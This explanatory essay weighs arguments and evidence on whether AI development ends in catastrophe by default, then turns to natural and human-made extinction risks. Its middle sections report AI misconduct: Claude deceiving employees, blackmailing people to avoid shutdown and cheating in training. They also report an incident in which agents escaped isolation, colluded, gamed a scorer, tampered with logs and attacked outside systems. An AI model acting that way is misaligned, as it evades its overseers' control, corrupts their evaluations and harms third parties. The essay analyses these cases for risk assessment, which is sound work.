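Yudkowsky and Soares make their prediction on the condition that developers use something like current techniques and understanding. This condition mostly affects the step about training. The other steps would apply just as well to a superintelligence that people built in 2100 while fully understanding what they were doing. MIRI expects that methods without the present defects exist in principle, but considers them a long-term hope. Evidence about what current training produces is therefore the most useful for judging the AI claim.

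The two authors are very confident, but their book's title slightly overstates their view. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, they say they don't mean to express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. They call extinction the most likely outcome "if we rush" into building AI smarter than humans.

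According to Kraus, Yudkowsky also told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. As reported, this is a stronger claim than the book's thesis because it has no condition attached. It would have to allow for the possibility that governments stop the companies, or that Roose dies of something else first, so it requires more evidence.

*Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* makes the more modest claim that disaster is likely "in the absence of specific countermeasures" if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. Here "default" means what happens if nobody intervenes.

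### Doubts about the steps

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions the step about resources and self-preservation, pointing out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If an action promotes a goal whenever it raises the chance of success even slightly, then getting more resources promotes almost every goal. But an AI that only has to translate a letter would gain almost nothing from a second data centre, and trying to seize one might get it shut down. The step is most convincing for open-ended goals, which more resources always serve, and for an AI with little to fear from the people whose resources it would take.

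Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open, one of which is how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to building space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can escalate faster than the operators can respond, and to computer security, where an adversary searches for every weakness. Kraus replies that analogies can also make the problem look easier. For example, AI development differs from evolution in having engineers who can stop the process, check the results and add new tests.

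Kraus's main reason for optimism is that AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds this too strong, because near-future systems might be clever enough to contribute useful ideas and still safe enough to work with.

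He also asks whether a misaligned superintelligence would win. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could make each of these steps harder. Companies and laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI models could continuously monitor the more powerful ones. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents that could oppose a rogue one.

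Kraus also questions what will happen before superintelligence arrives. He finds it implausible that Sable's developers would do no serious safety testing, and that nobody would suspect an AI even after years of plague. He expects that visible harm from weaker systems could push governments to act. If they did, catastrophe would be less likely overall, but this wouldn't refute the AI claim.

Much of this disagreement depends on how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system that could kill everyone. Methods that worked on the weaker systems might fail on that one, and nobody would get a second attempt. If the change is gradual, developers can learn from each generation before building the next. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a sharp break. Without one, their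 near-certainty is hard to justify, though the danger could still be serious.

### Four ways to survive

Kraus doesn't put numbers on his questions. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, offers a way to do so. It reduces the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail.

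1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: some powerful AI would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

The authors see problems with all four. A technical plateau would have to hold despite the money and talent now going into AI. It would also have to stop more than superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous enough if they controlled weapons and much of the economy. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every country and company would have a reason to break it. Alignment is difficult partly because AI and people may compete for resources, and partly because people's plans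 to control AI could themselves create conflict.

One objection to oversight is that every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and even a small chance of failure adds up over a long period. Even if AI speeds up safety research, new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. On this view, AI is a continuing state risk as well as a single dangerous step.

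To estimate the probability of doom, the authors compare the four stories to four coin tosses. Humanity survives if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, and it is destroyed only if all four land tails. The calculation therefore multiplies the chances of failure, each on the assumption that everything before it has failed. (A caption in the paper says to multiply the chances of the survival stories themselves, but this is a slip, and the figures above it are right.)

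One of their imaginary forecasters, the "alignment fan", gives the stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The chances of failure are then 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, and the probability of doom is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

or about 22%. This figure includes the possibility that extremely powerful AI never appears. The AI claim supposes that it does, so the first two coins have already landed tails and only the last two matter:

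0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

The same adjustment changes the result for each of their forecasters. The last column below follows from their numbers, though they don't calculate it.

| Forecaster | Chances of the four stories | Doom overall | Doom if extremely powerful AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
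| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The adjustment matters for a forecaster like the cultural plateau fan, who puts the overall probability of doom slightly below one half but considers doom likely if the ban fails and extremely powerful AI appears.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the overall risk of doom is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so alignment or oversight would have to work at least 75% of the time to keep the risk below 5%. They think the difficulties they describe make it hard to be that confident.

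This argues against complacency, but it is far from showing that AI development ends in catastrophe by default. The forecasters are invented, and the inputs are guesses. The paper covers a few thousand years, during which the methods of building AI could change completely, while the AI claim is about current methods. The paper's "doom" also includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

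The method also starts from destruction and asks what could prevent it, so the estimate comes out too high if the list leaves out a way of surviving. The authors acknowledge that one could add an entry for other survival stories. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for a disaster would instead give too low an estimate if it left out a route to disaster.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives a similar list in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*: a technical obstacle, a moratorium, and the possibility that alignment is much easier than expected or even "solved by default". In that phrase, the default is a good outcome that happens without any special effort. Häggström finds all three plausible and claims only that there is a substantial risk of AI killing everyone. He asks opponents of a moratorium how likely they think the other two outcomes are, since they are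 relying on them.

### What laboratory tests have found

Several experiments bear on whether current training produces the intended goals. Amodei describes some of Anthropic's own in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In one, researchers gave Claude, the company's AI model, training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic employees and undermined their instructions. In another, they told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Leading models from other companies often did the same.

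Critics say that such experiments trap a model in a situation where bad behaviour is the natural response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. He gives a good example from environments that Anthropic really used to train Claude. Cheating was possible in them, and Anthropic told Claude not to cheat. Claude cheated anyway, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person.

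Anthropic solved this problem by reversing the instruction. It told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand the environments. Cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad, and the wider misbehaviour stopped.

This experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a character nobody intended, which is what we would expect if the AI claim is right and nobody intervenes. The researchers also found the cause and removed it, which is mildly encouraging about present efforts. But they could only fix a problem they could see, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they could see such a problem in a much more capable system. Amodei expects training to contain many such traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late.

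Anthropic has also found evidence that tests can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could tell it was being tested during some of the company's checks before release. When researchers directly altered a test model's beliefs so that it took the situation to be real, it behaved worse. This is part of what Bostrom's treacherous turn requires, but it isn't evidence of a long-term plan to escape. The researchers found the difference by intervening inside the model, a method that Bostrom's argument about outward behaviour doesn't rule out. Whether it would work on a superintelligence is unknown.

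### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was more serious than a staged experiment because the agents attacked real organisations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking internal tests of their hacking ability when they got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased, highly capable research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

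Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from the AI safety group Redwood Research. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts to work from, as well as over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

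Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says that about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly separate environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them worked together on the attack on Hugging Face.

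People at OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI halted the test on 19 July, according to a timeline in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

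The incident fits two steps of the argument for the AI claim. The agents sought internet access and control of other computers to get a better score, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. They also pursued the score instead of the task it was supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a common problem in training and testing. One lesson OpenAI lists is that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. MIRI had predicted much the same thing, that the relentlessness that makes an AI useful on long tasks also makes it treat human restrictions as obstacles.

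Other details fit the argument less well. The agents put great effort into fooling a scorer, but that is very different from wanting to control the world. A passage in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* shows that at least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious. On the other hand, hundreds of agents joined an attack, which makes Kraus's hope that other AI agents would restrain a rogue one look weaker. Amodei gives a reason to expect many agents to go wrong together, which is that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may fail in similar ways.

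How the incident bears on the "default" depends on what someone means by the word. Because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, the incident is partly evidence of what capable agents do when few people intervene. The June alert is more relevant to what happens if present efforts continue unchanged. The company's monitoring worked, but the people who received the warning let the test continue.

The incident could also make a catastrophe less likely by alarming people. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators from METR, uses the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that it might be the last one we get. Cappelen and colleagues argue that accidents may be among the most plausible routes to a ban on more powerful AI. They worry that, by preventing small accidents, safety measures could remove the pressure for a ban that would prevent a large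 one. If they are right, the incident could both support the AI claim and reduce the chance that anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions.

Nobody can infer from this what a superintelligence would do. OpenAI was able to stop the agents, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. An Axios explainer on how AI could kill everyone cites that conclusion and says AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. The explainer also lists gaining access to real-world systems, which the agents did manage in July.

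The cause of the behaviour would be more informative than the damage it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether this kind of misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether a company's planned remedy addresses the cause. If a few badly designed training environments were responsible, developers can correct them, and the incident is weak evidence about superintelligence. If the behaviour tends to appear whenever developers train agents to persist at hard problems, it supports MIRI's view much more strongly, because companies want such agents. Six days of investigation, over a period that OpenAI defined, couldn't be expected to settle this. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

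### Can anyone predict AI behaviour from first principles?

Amodei thinks AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but he rejects the argument that it is bound to. The pessimistic position, as he describes it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that developers train a model on many different tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from humanity. He says this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for "definitive proof". In his decade-plus of working with AI systems, he has found that tidy theories about them often turn out to be wrong, and that it is especially hard to predict how a model will generalise from millions of training environments to new situations.

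He also disputes the assumption that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and according to Anthropic's research they acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from it. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than create a new goal. A model with the persona of a decent person might not seek power just because power would be useful.

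But personas can also be dangerous. Amodei suggests that an AI might learn to rebel from science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because of how people treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He concludes that misalignment is not inevitable "or even probable" from first principles, but that intelligence, persistence and poor control together are a recipe for existential danger. He doesn't think catastrophe is the expected result, so he rejects the AI claim as worded here. That fits his estimate of 10–25%.

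In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to this treatment of the argument. He says Amodei was uncharitable to describe his opponents as predicting that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity. He also calls Amodei's reply a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. Häggström says everyone agrees that there are complications. He thinks that if working at an AI company has taught Amodei why the predictions will fail in a way that is good for humanity, Amodei should tell the public the reasons.

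Häggström is right that complexity by itself is not reassuring. If people can't predict how an AI will behave, they can't be confident that it will be safe. Amodei's point about unpredictability is a good objection to Yudkowsky's 99.5%, and equally to any estimate close to zero.

However, Häggström is a little unfair, because the account of personas is a concrete reason of the kind he asks for. But it may not remain true of more capable systems. Amodei acknowledges that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they improve, because long tasks require it. Companies are also training them to complete such tasks. If that training comes to matter more than what the systems learned from human writing, future systems could resemble the single-minded agents of Bostrom's argument.

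The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each view. Hundreds of agents pursued a score for days, as Bostrom's agents would, but one agent refused because the attack was malicious, which looks more like one of Amodei's personas. The incident doesn't show which pattern would dominate in a superintelligence. The evidence so far makes it hard to dismiss the claim that AI development ends in catastrophe by default, but it doesn't justify near-certainty.

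### Facts that don't bear on the AI claim

Several facts often cited in arguments about doom are irrelevant to the claim that AI development ends in catastrophe by default, because they don't affect what would happen once somebody built superintelligence.

- The rate at which asteroids hit the Earth has nothing to do with the goals that training produces.
- Deaths from ageing may affect how much risk people are willing to accept from AI, but they don't affect how large that risk is.
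- Falling birth rates might weaken a society that never built superintelligence. They don't make superintelligence any easier to align.
- The risk of nuclear war affects whether anyone will get the chance to build superintelligence, but not what would happen if somebody did.

International tension could matter indirectly, for instance if it led governments to race each other and neglect safety.

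## What natural hazards show about humanity's future without AI

A civilisation without superintelligence would still face asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and, in the very long run, the Sun. Natural hazards are the easiest part of the no-AI claim to check, because humanity has always lived with them and how long it has survived is evidence of how dangerous they are.

### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

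*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) sets an upper limit on that rate using only the time that humans have already survived. The method therefore doesn't depend on observing how often humans go extinct, which nobody can do, or on adding up the risks from known hazards, which might omit one that nobody has discovered.

They start from fossils showing that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and they assume that natural hazards carry the same risk of extinction every year. If that yearly risk is *μ*, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

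e^(−*μt*)

If the risk of extinction from natural hazards were 1 in 14,000 per year, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it almost certain that the true risk is lower. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would have been one in ten. Humans could have been that lucky, so the researchers are only modestly confident that the risk is below that level.

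A longer record gives a lower ceiling, as their figures for three starting points show.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| A possibly modern human fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
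| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row covers the whole genus *Homo*, including extinct species such as *Homo erectus*. It lowers the ceiling tenfold, but it uses the survival of the genus as evidence about one species, even though several species in the genus died out during those two million years. The median hominin species (humans and their close extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. A species with a constant yearly risk of one in a million would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years, so the fossils suggest a risk of very roughly that size. For mammals in general, the highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is a little under two in a million per year.

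The figures in the table are only upper bounds. A species with a yearly extinction risk of one in a billion would very likely survive 200,000 years, so we can't infer from the length of the record how far the true risk is below these bounds.

### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate such risks from the historical record will therefore systematically underestimate them. In a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the host illustrated the problem by imagining thousands of planets with humans on them. However high the risk, people on the few planets where humans survived would see no extinction in their past and conclude that they were safe.

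Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that survivors in a very dangerous world would usually have short records. Before a species can study its own past, it has to develop something like language, writing or science. If that step can happen by chance at any time, species that reach it despite a high risk of extinction will mostly have reached it early. Suppose the step would normally take a million years, but the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000. The few lineages that succeeded would typically do so after about 1,000 years, because hardly any would last longer. Humans have a much longer record, so it is still evidence of low risk. In this model, the bias raises the 1 in 87,000 ceiling by a factor of about 1.6 at most, and the 1 in 14,000 ceiling by only about 1.2.

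The reply fails if the step always takes about the same time. If no species could develop science in less than 200,000 years, anyone who asked the question would have a record at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it allows for no luck in how quickly a culture develops. They point out that some people in Africa were making artwork and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

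That is decent evidence that the timing could have varied, though being able to make art is far from being able to date fossils. When 80,000 Hours pressed Ord on the issue, he said that none of his book's arguments rely on a theory of observer selection, but that some of its conclusions could be in doubt if certain theories were true. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) rejects the objection more thoroughly, arguing that the historical record doesn't have this bias.

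Other species provide a check that depends less on how the dispute is settled. Humans could have evolved whether or not some unrelated mammal died out ten million years ago, so mammal extinction rates are much less open to the bias, and they are well below the 1 in 14,000 ceiling. There have also been about 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

We can't use the record of mammal extinctions to estimate the risk from hazards that would destroy the whole planet, because we could only observe a planet that had survived. One such hazard is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom derive an upper limit on the rate of such events that avoids this bias. Ord explains that if these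 events were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction had time to reach them. Earth formed late enough to make a high rate very unlikely.

### Ord's one in 10,000

In his 2020 book, *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of the main natural hazards would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gave about 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, and 1 in a billion for exploding stars. His total for natural hazards, as McAleese reports, is also about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from supervolcanoes, though Ord means these figures as orders of magnitude. The total is equivalent to about 1 in a million per year, close to what the lifespans of other human species suggest.

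Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from a supervolcano in the next century combines a fairly well-founded number with a guess. He puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption, which throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock, at about 1 in 200 over the same period. The guess is that about one in fifty of these eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe. At a rate of 1 in 200 per century, people have already lived through around ten. That record makes it very unlikely that each eruption has a 50% chance of wiping people out, but we can't use it to distinguish a 2% chance from zero.

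More recent work gives some reason to think that 2% is too high. Researchers once suspected that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that newer evidence makes this unlikely and that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could cause human extinction. The volcanic events that helped cause mass extinctions were flood basalts, which are lava flows that last hundreds of thousands of years and occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

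Ord returned to the subject in *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, but concentrated on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The 2025 review still uses his figure for asteroids and the upper limit from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

### Why modern society complicates the record

The survival record applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Building cities has not made an asteroid more likely to hit Earth, but the damage it does depends partly on how people live. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) argues that the record is therefore little evidence of how well modern civilisation would cope. A solar storm, for example, could do great harm to a society that relies on electricity but would not have affected hunter-gatherers. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, and the present global economy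 for far less, so most of the 200,000-year record is no evidence about civilisational collapse.

Disease is the clearest case because people travel more than their ancestors did, so an outbreak that would once have stayed in one valley can reach every continent. For this reason, Ord doesn't class even naturally occurring pandemics as a natural risk. He estimates their risk separately, at 1 in 10,000 per century, weighing the extra travel against medicine, quarantine and how widely people are spread across the world.

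Baum is right that the record can't settle the risk of collapse. His argument weakens the extinction estimate less, because modern conditions would have to make people much more vulnerable to change the conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern life would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year, or by at least 870 using the lowest ceiling on the old risk. Some modern conditions also make people less vulnerable. Ord told 80,000 Hours that early humans spent about 130,000 years on a single continent, whereas people now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops.

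The no-AI claim requires a collapse to be permanent, and researchers disagree about how often one would be. Baum says that Bostrom and Ord expect survivors to recover in most cases, while a 2019 paper with Baum as lead author is less optimistic. Baum gives a good reason to be less sure of the 1 in 10,000 figure, especially if the loss includes permanent collapse, but he doesn't try to quantify all the natural risks or offer a higher figure.

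### From one century to a million years

Suppose Ord's figure is right and never changes. The risk of a natural existential catastrophe then builds up as follows:

| Period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 1% |
| 100,000 years | 9.5% |
| 1 million years | 63% |
| 10 million years | 99.995% |

The same natural hazards that pose a negligible danger this century (first row) are practically certain to destroy humanity eventually (last row). Joscha Bach's "long enough time span" could therefore be millions of years.

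The table may also be too pessimistic about the distant future, because it assumes that people spend ten million years without getting any better at protecting themselves. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a more general formula for a risk that changes over time. If *H* is the total of all the yearly rates up to some date, the probability of surviving past that date is

e^(−*H*)

Eventual extinction is certain only if *H* grows without limit. A constant rate meets this condition, however low it is, but a falling rate may not.

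If a risk starts at 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the risks over all centuries add up to 2%, and humanity has a 98% chance of never succumbing to them.

The result is different if the risk falls more slowly, from 1% in the first century to a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks has no limit, so extinction is certain eventually, but the sum grows so slowly that extinction can be too remote to matter to anyone. The probability of extinction would be only about 9% after a million years. It would take more than 10^31 years to reach 50%, whereas the universe is a little under 14 billion years old.

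Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, shows how easy it is to overlook that a yearly risk can fall. He writes that even infinitesimal probabilities accumulate over vast periods, so that disaster may approach certainty. The risk he means there comes from technological progress, which he also thinks humanity needs in order to survive. Anyone who uses this accumulation to argue that humanity is doomed without AI also has to argue that, without superintelligence, the yearly risk wouldn't fall fast enough to keep the total well below certainty.

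Some risk may be impossible to remove. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list the rate of vacuum collapse as less than once in a billion years, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend against it, even with superintelligence. If the true rate is above zero and never falls, something will eventually destroy humanity whether or not anyone builds AI.

### The Sun's deadline

The Sun is different because its effect on Earth doesn't depend on chance. It brightens slowly as it ages and will eventually make the Earth too hot to live on. While discussing climate change with 80,000 Hours, Ord described the mechanism as a runaway greenhouse effect, in which evaporating oceans add water vapour to the air, which traps more heat and evaporates more water until the oceans are gone. He cited research suggesting that carbon dioxide alone could not cause this at any concentration, but that a brighter Sun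 could.

Published estimates of how long Earth has left differ widely, partly because they refer to different events. Baum says Earth will remain habitable for roughly one billion years, until the Sun makes it too warm. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say it will become uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Mandel's figure of five to six billion years is for when the Sun will swell into a red giant and engulf the planet, long after the surface has become too hot. Baum's figure is the most cautious one to use because it is the earliest.

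A billion years is 5,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. If natural risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting that long. The Sun becomes the decisive threat only if people first reduce the other hazards enormously, and a civilisation that could do that would be much more capable than ours.

Baum mentions that such a civilisation could also block some of the sunlight or move the Earth further from the Sun, although he thinks it might by then be easier to live somewhere else. Mandel reasonably calls the Sun an inevitable doom unless humans develop technologies that don't yet exist, but those technologies need not include superintelligence. Even if they did, a civilisation that spent a thousand years learning to build it safely would have used a millionth of the available time.

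As a reason to doubt that people will have so long to prepare, Mandel cites J. Richard Gott's estimate that *Homo sapiens* will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total, with 95% confidence. Gott's method assumes that we are living at a random point in our species' history, and it uses no information about any particular danger. The estimate makes a lifespan of billions of years look unlikely, but it doesn't show what will kill us or whether AI would help. Even the lower end of the range leaves about 5,000 more years.

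### Whether the defences need superintelligence

McAleese suggests that an aligned superintelligence could deal with natural hazards by inventing protective technologies, or by settling space so that civilisation would survive the Earth's destruction. The no-AI claim, though, depends on whether people could reduce these risks enough without a superintelligence.

Asteroids are the most encouraging case. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and first proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. The United States then set up a programme to search for dangerous asteroids, with support from both parties in Congress. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, astronomers believed they had found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, the size that threatens extinction, and about 95% of the roughly 920 between one and 10 kilometres. None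 of the largest will hit the Earth in the next century.

Finding asteroids lets astronomers estimate the risk from particular objects instead of relying on a long-run average. An asteroid at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, according to a figure cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, so the chance in an average century is about 1 in 5,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have used telescopes and ordinary computers to work out where most of the large asteroids are going.

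Deflecting an asteroid is harder. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. This showed that people can change an asteroid's path, but an equally dense asteroid 10 kilometres across would have roughly 240,000 times the mass of Dimorphos. While writing his book, Ord learned that none of the deflection methods being discussed would work on asteroids large enough to threaten humanity's survival.

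Ord says that very large comets are about as likely to hit the Earth as asteroids of the same size, but are faster and harder to detect because they fall in from the distant solar system. Superintelligence might help considerably with this. But the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across will hit in an average century is only about 1 in 1.5 million, so even if large comets double the risk of an impact that size, people have a very long time to find a solution without it.

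Supervolcanoes make up most of Ord's total, and nobody knows how to predict or prevent an eruption. Scientists have never watched one build up, so they don't know what the warning signs are. People might still survive one. The main danger is that particles high in the atmosphere would cool and darken the Earth for long enough to ruin harvests. A large asteroid would threaten people in much the same way, so food stores and ways of producing food with little sunlight would help protect against both. The researcher David Denkenberger has worked on how to feed everyone through such a disaster, and none of the basic ideas requires a machine smarter than people.

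When Ord's interviewers raised the idea of preventing eruptions, for instance by piling a mountain on top of the volcano, he worried that this could make things worse. The existing risk is so low that even a small chance of causing an eruption might outweigh the benefit. The same caution applies to building superintelligence if the only reason is to protect people from natural hazards.

All of these defences depend on a society that can maintain telescopes, launch spacecraft and store food for generations. Natural hazards are unlikely to end such a society soon, but wars, engineered diseases or a long decline might, and humanity has no 200,000-year record of surviving those.

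## What human-made hazards and decline show about a future without AI

People have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, and the tools to redesign a virus for only a few decades, so surviving this long is weak evidence of safety. If we assume that the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons stayed the same from 1945 to 2026, we can use the same formula that sets a ceiling on natural risk. The ceiling for nuclear weapons is far higher than the one for natural risk.

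| Chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk from natural hazards (200,000 years) | Yearly risk from nuclear weapons (81 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 35 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 6 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 35 would add up to 94% over a century. The record is therefore compatible with anything from no risk of extinction by nuclear war to near-certain extinction within a hundred years. To narrow that range, people have to work out how such a disaster would unfold and what might stop it.

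### Nuclear war

Bostrom (2019) writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilisation. He adds that scholars working in formerly secret archives have found several incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though the scholars dispute how close. Those incidents are evidence about how easily a nuclear war could start, but not about whether it would kill everyone.

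To cause extinction, a war would have to kill people far from any target. The most plausible way is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. Harvests would fail, as they would after a supervolcano eruption. But the famine would also have to outlast every food store and kill every fishing community. A collapse requires much less, since trade and government could break down over most of the world while hundreds of millions of people survived. Only a permanent collapse would fit the no-AI claim, though.

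Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1% over the next hundred years. If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have an even chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for roughly 70,000 years.

The risk may not stay there, because it depends on technology. Bostrom explains that by the mid-1960s each superpower had weapons that could survive an attack, mainly on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. An invention that made submarines easy to track could remove that protection. Each side might then attack for fear that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war.

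### Engineered pandemics

A pathogen can spread to people whom no missile is aimed at, and someone might make one without a government's resources. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes researchers who accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier, raising the worry that someone could do the same to a human disease. He also thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now than when Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to acquire them in the 1980s and 1990s.

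Here too, extinction is much harder to cause than collapse. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, about ten times as many as lived ten thousand years ago. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach the most remote settlements and people who had isolated themselves, and kill those with unusual resistance. The survivors might still be too scattered to keep hospitals and power stations running, so their number alone doesn't rule out a permanent collapse.

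Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next hundred years, thirty times his figure for nuclear war. If the risk stayed at 3% per century, humanity would have an even chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for about 2,300 years. This estimate supports the no-AI claim more than those for any other particular hazard besides AI, but it still leaves far more time than most proposed delays to superintelligence would take.

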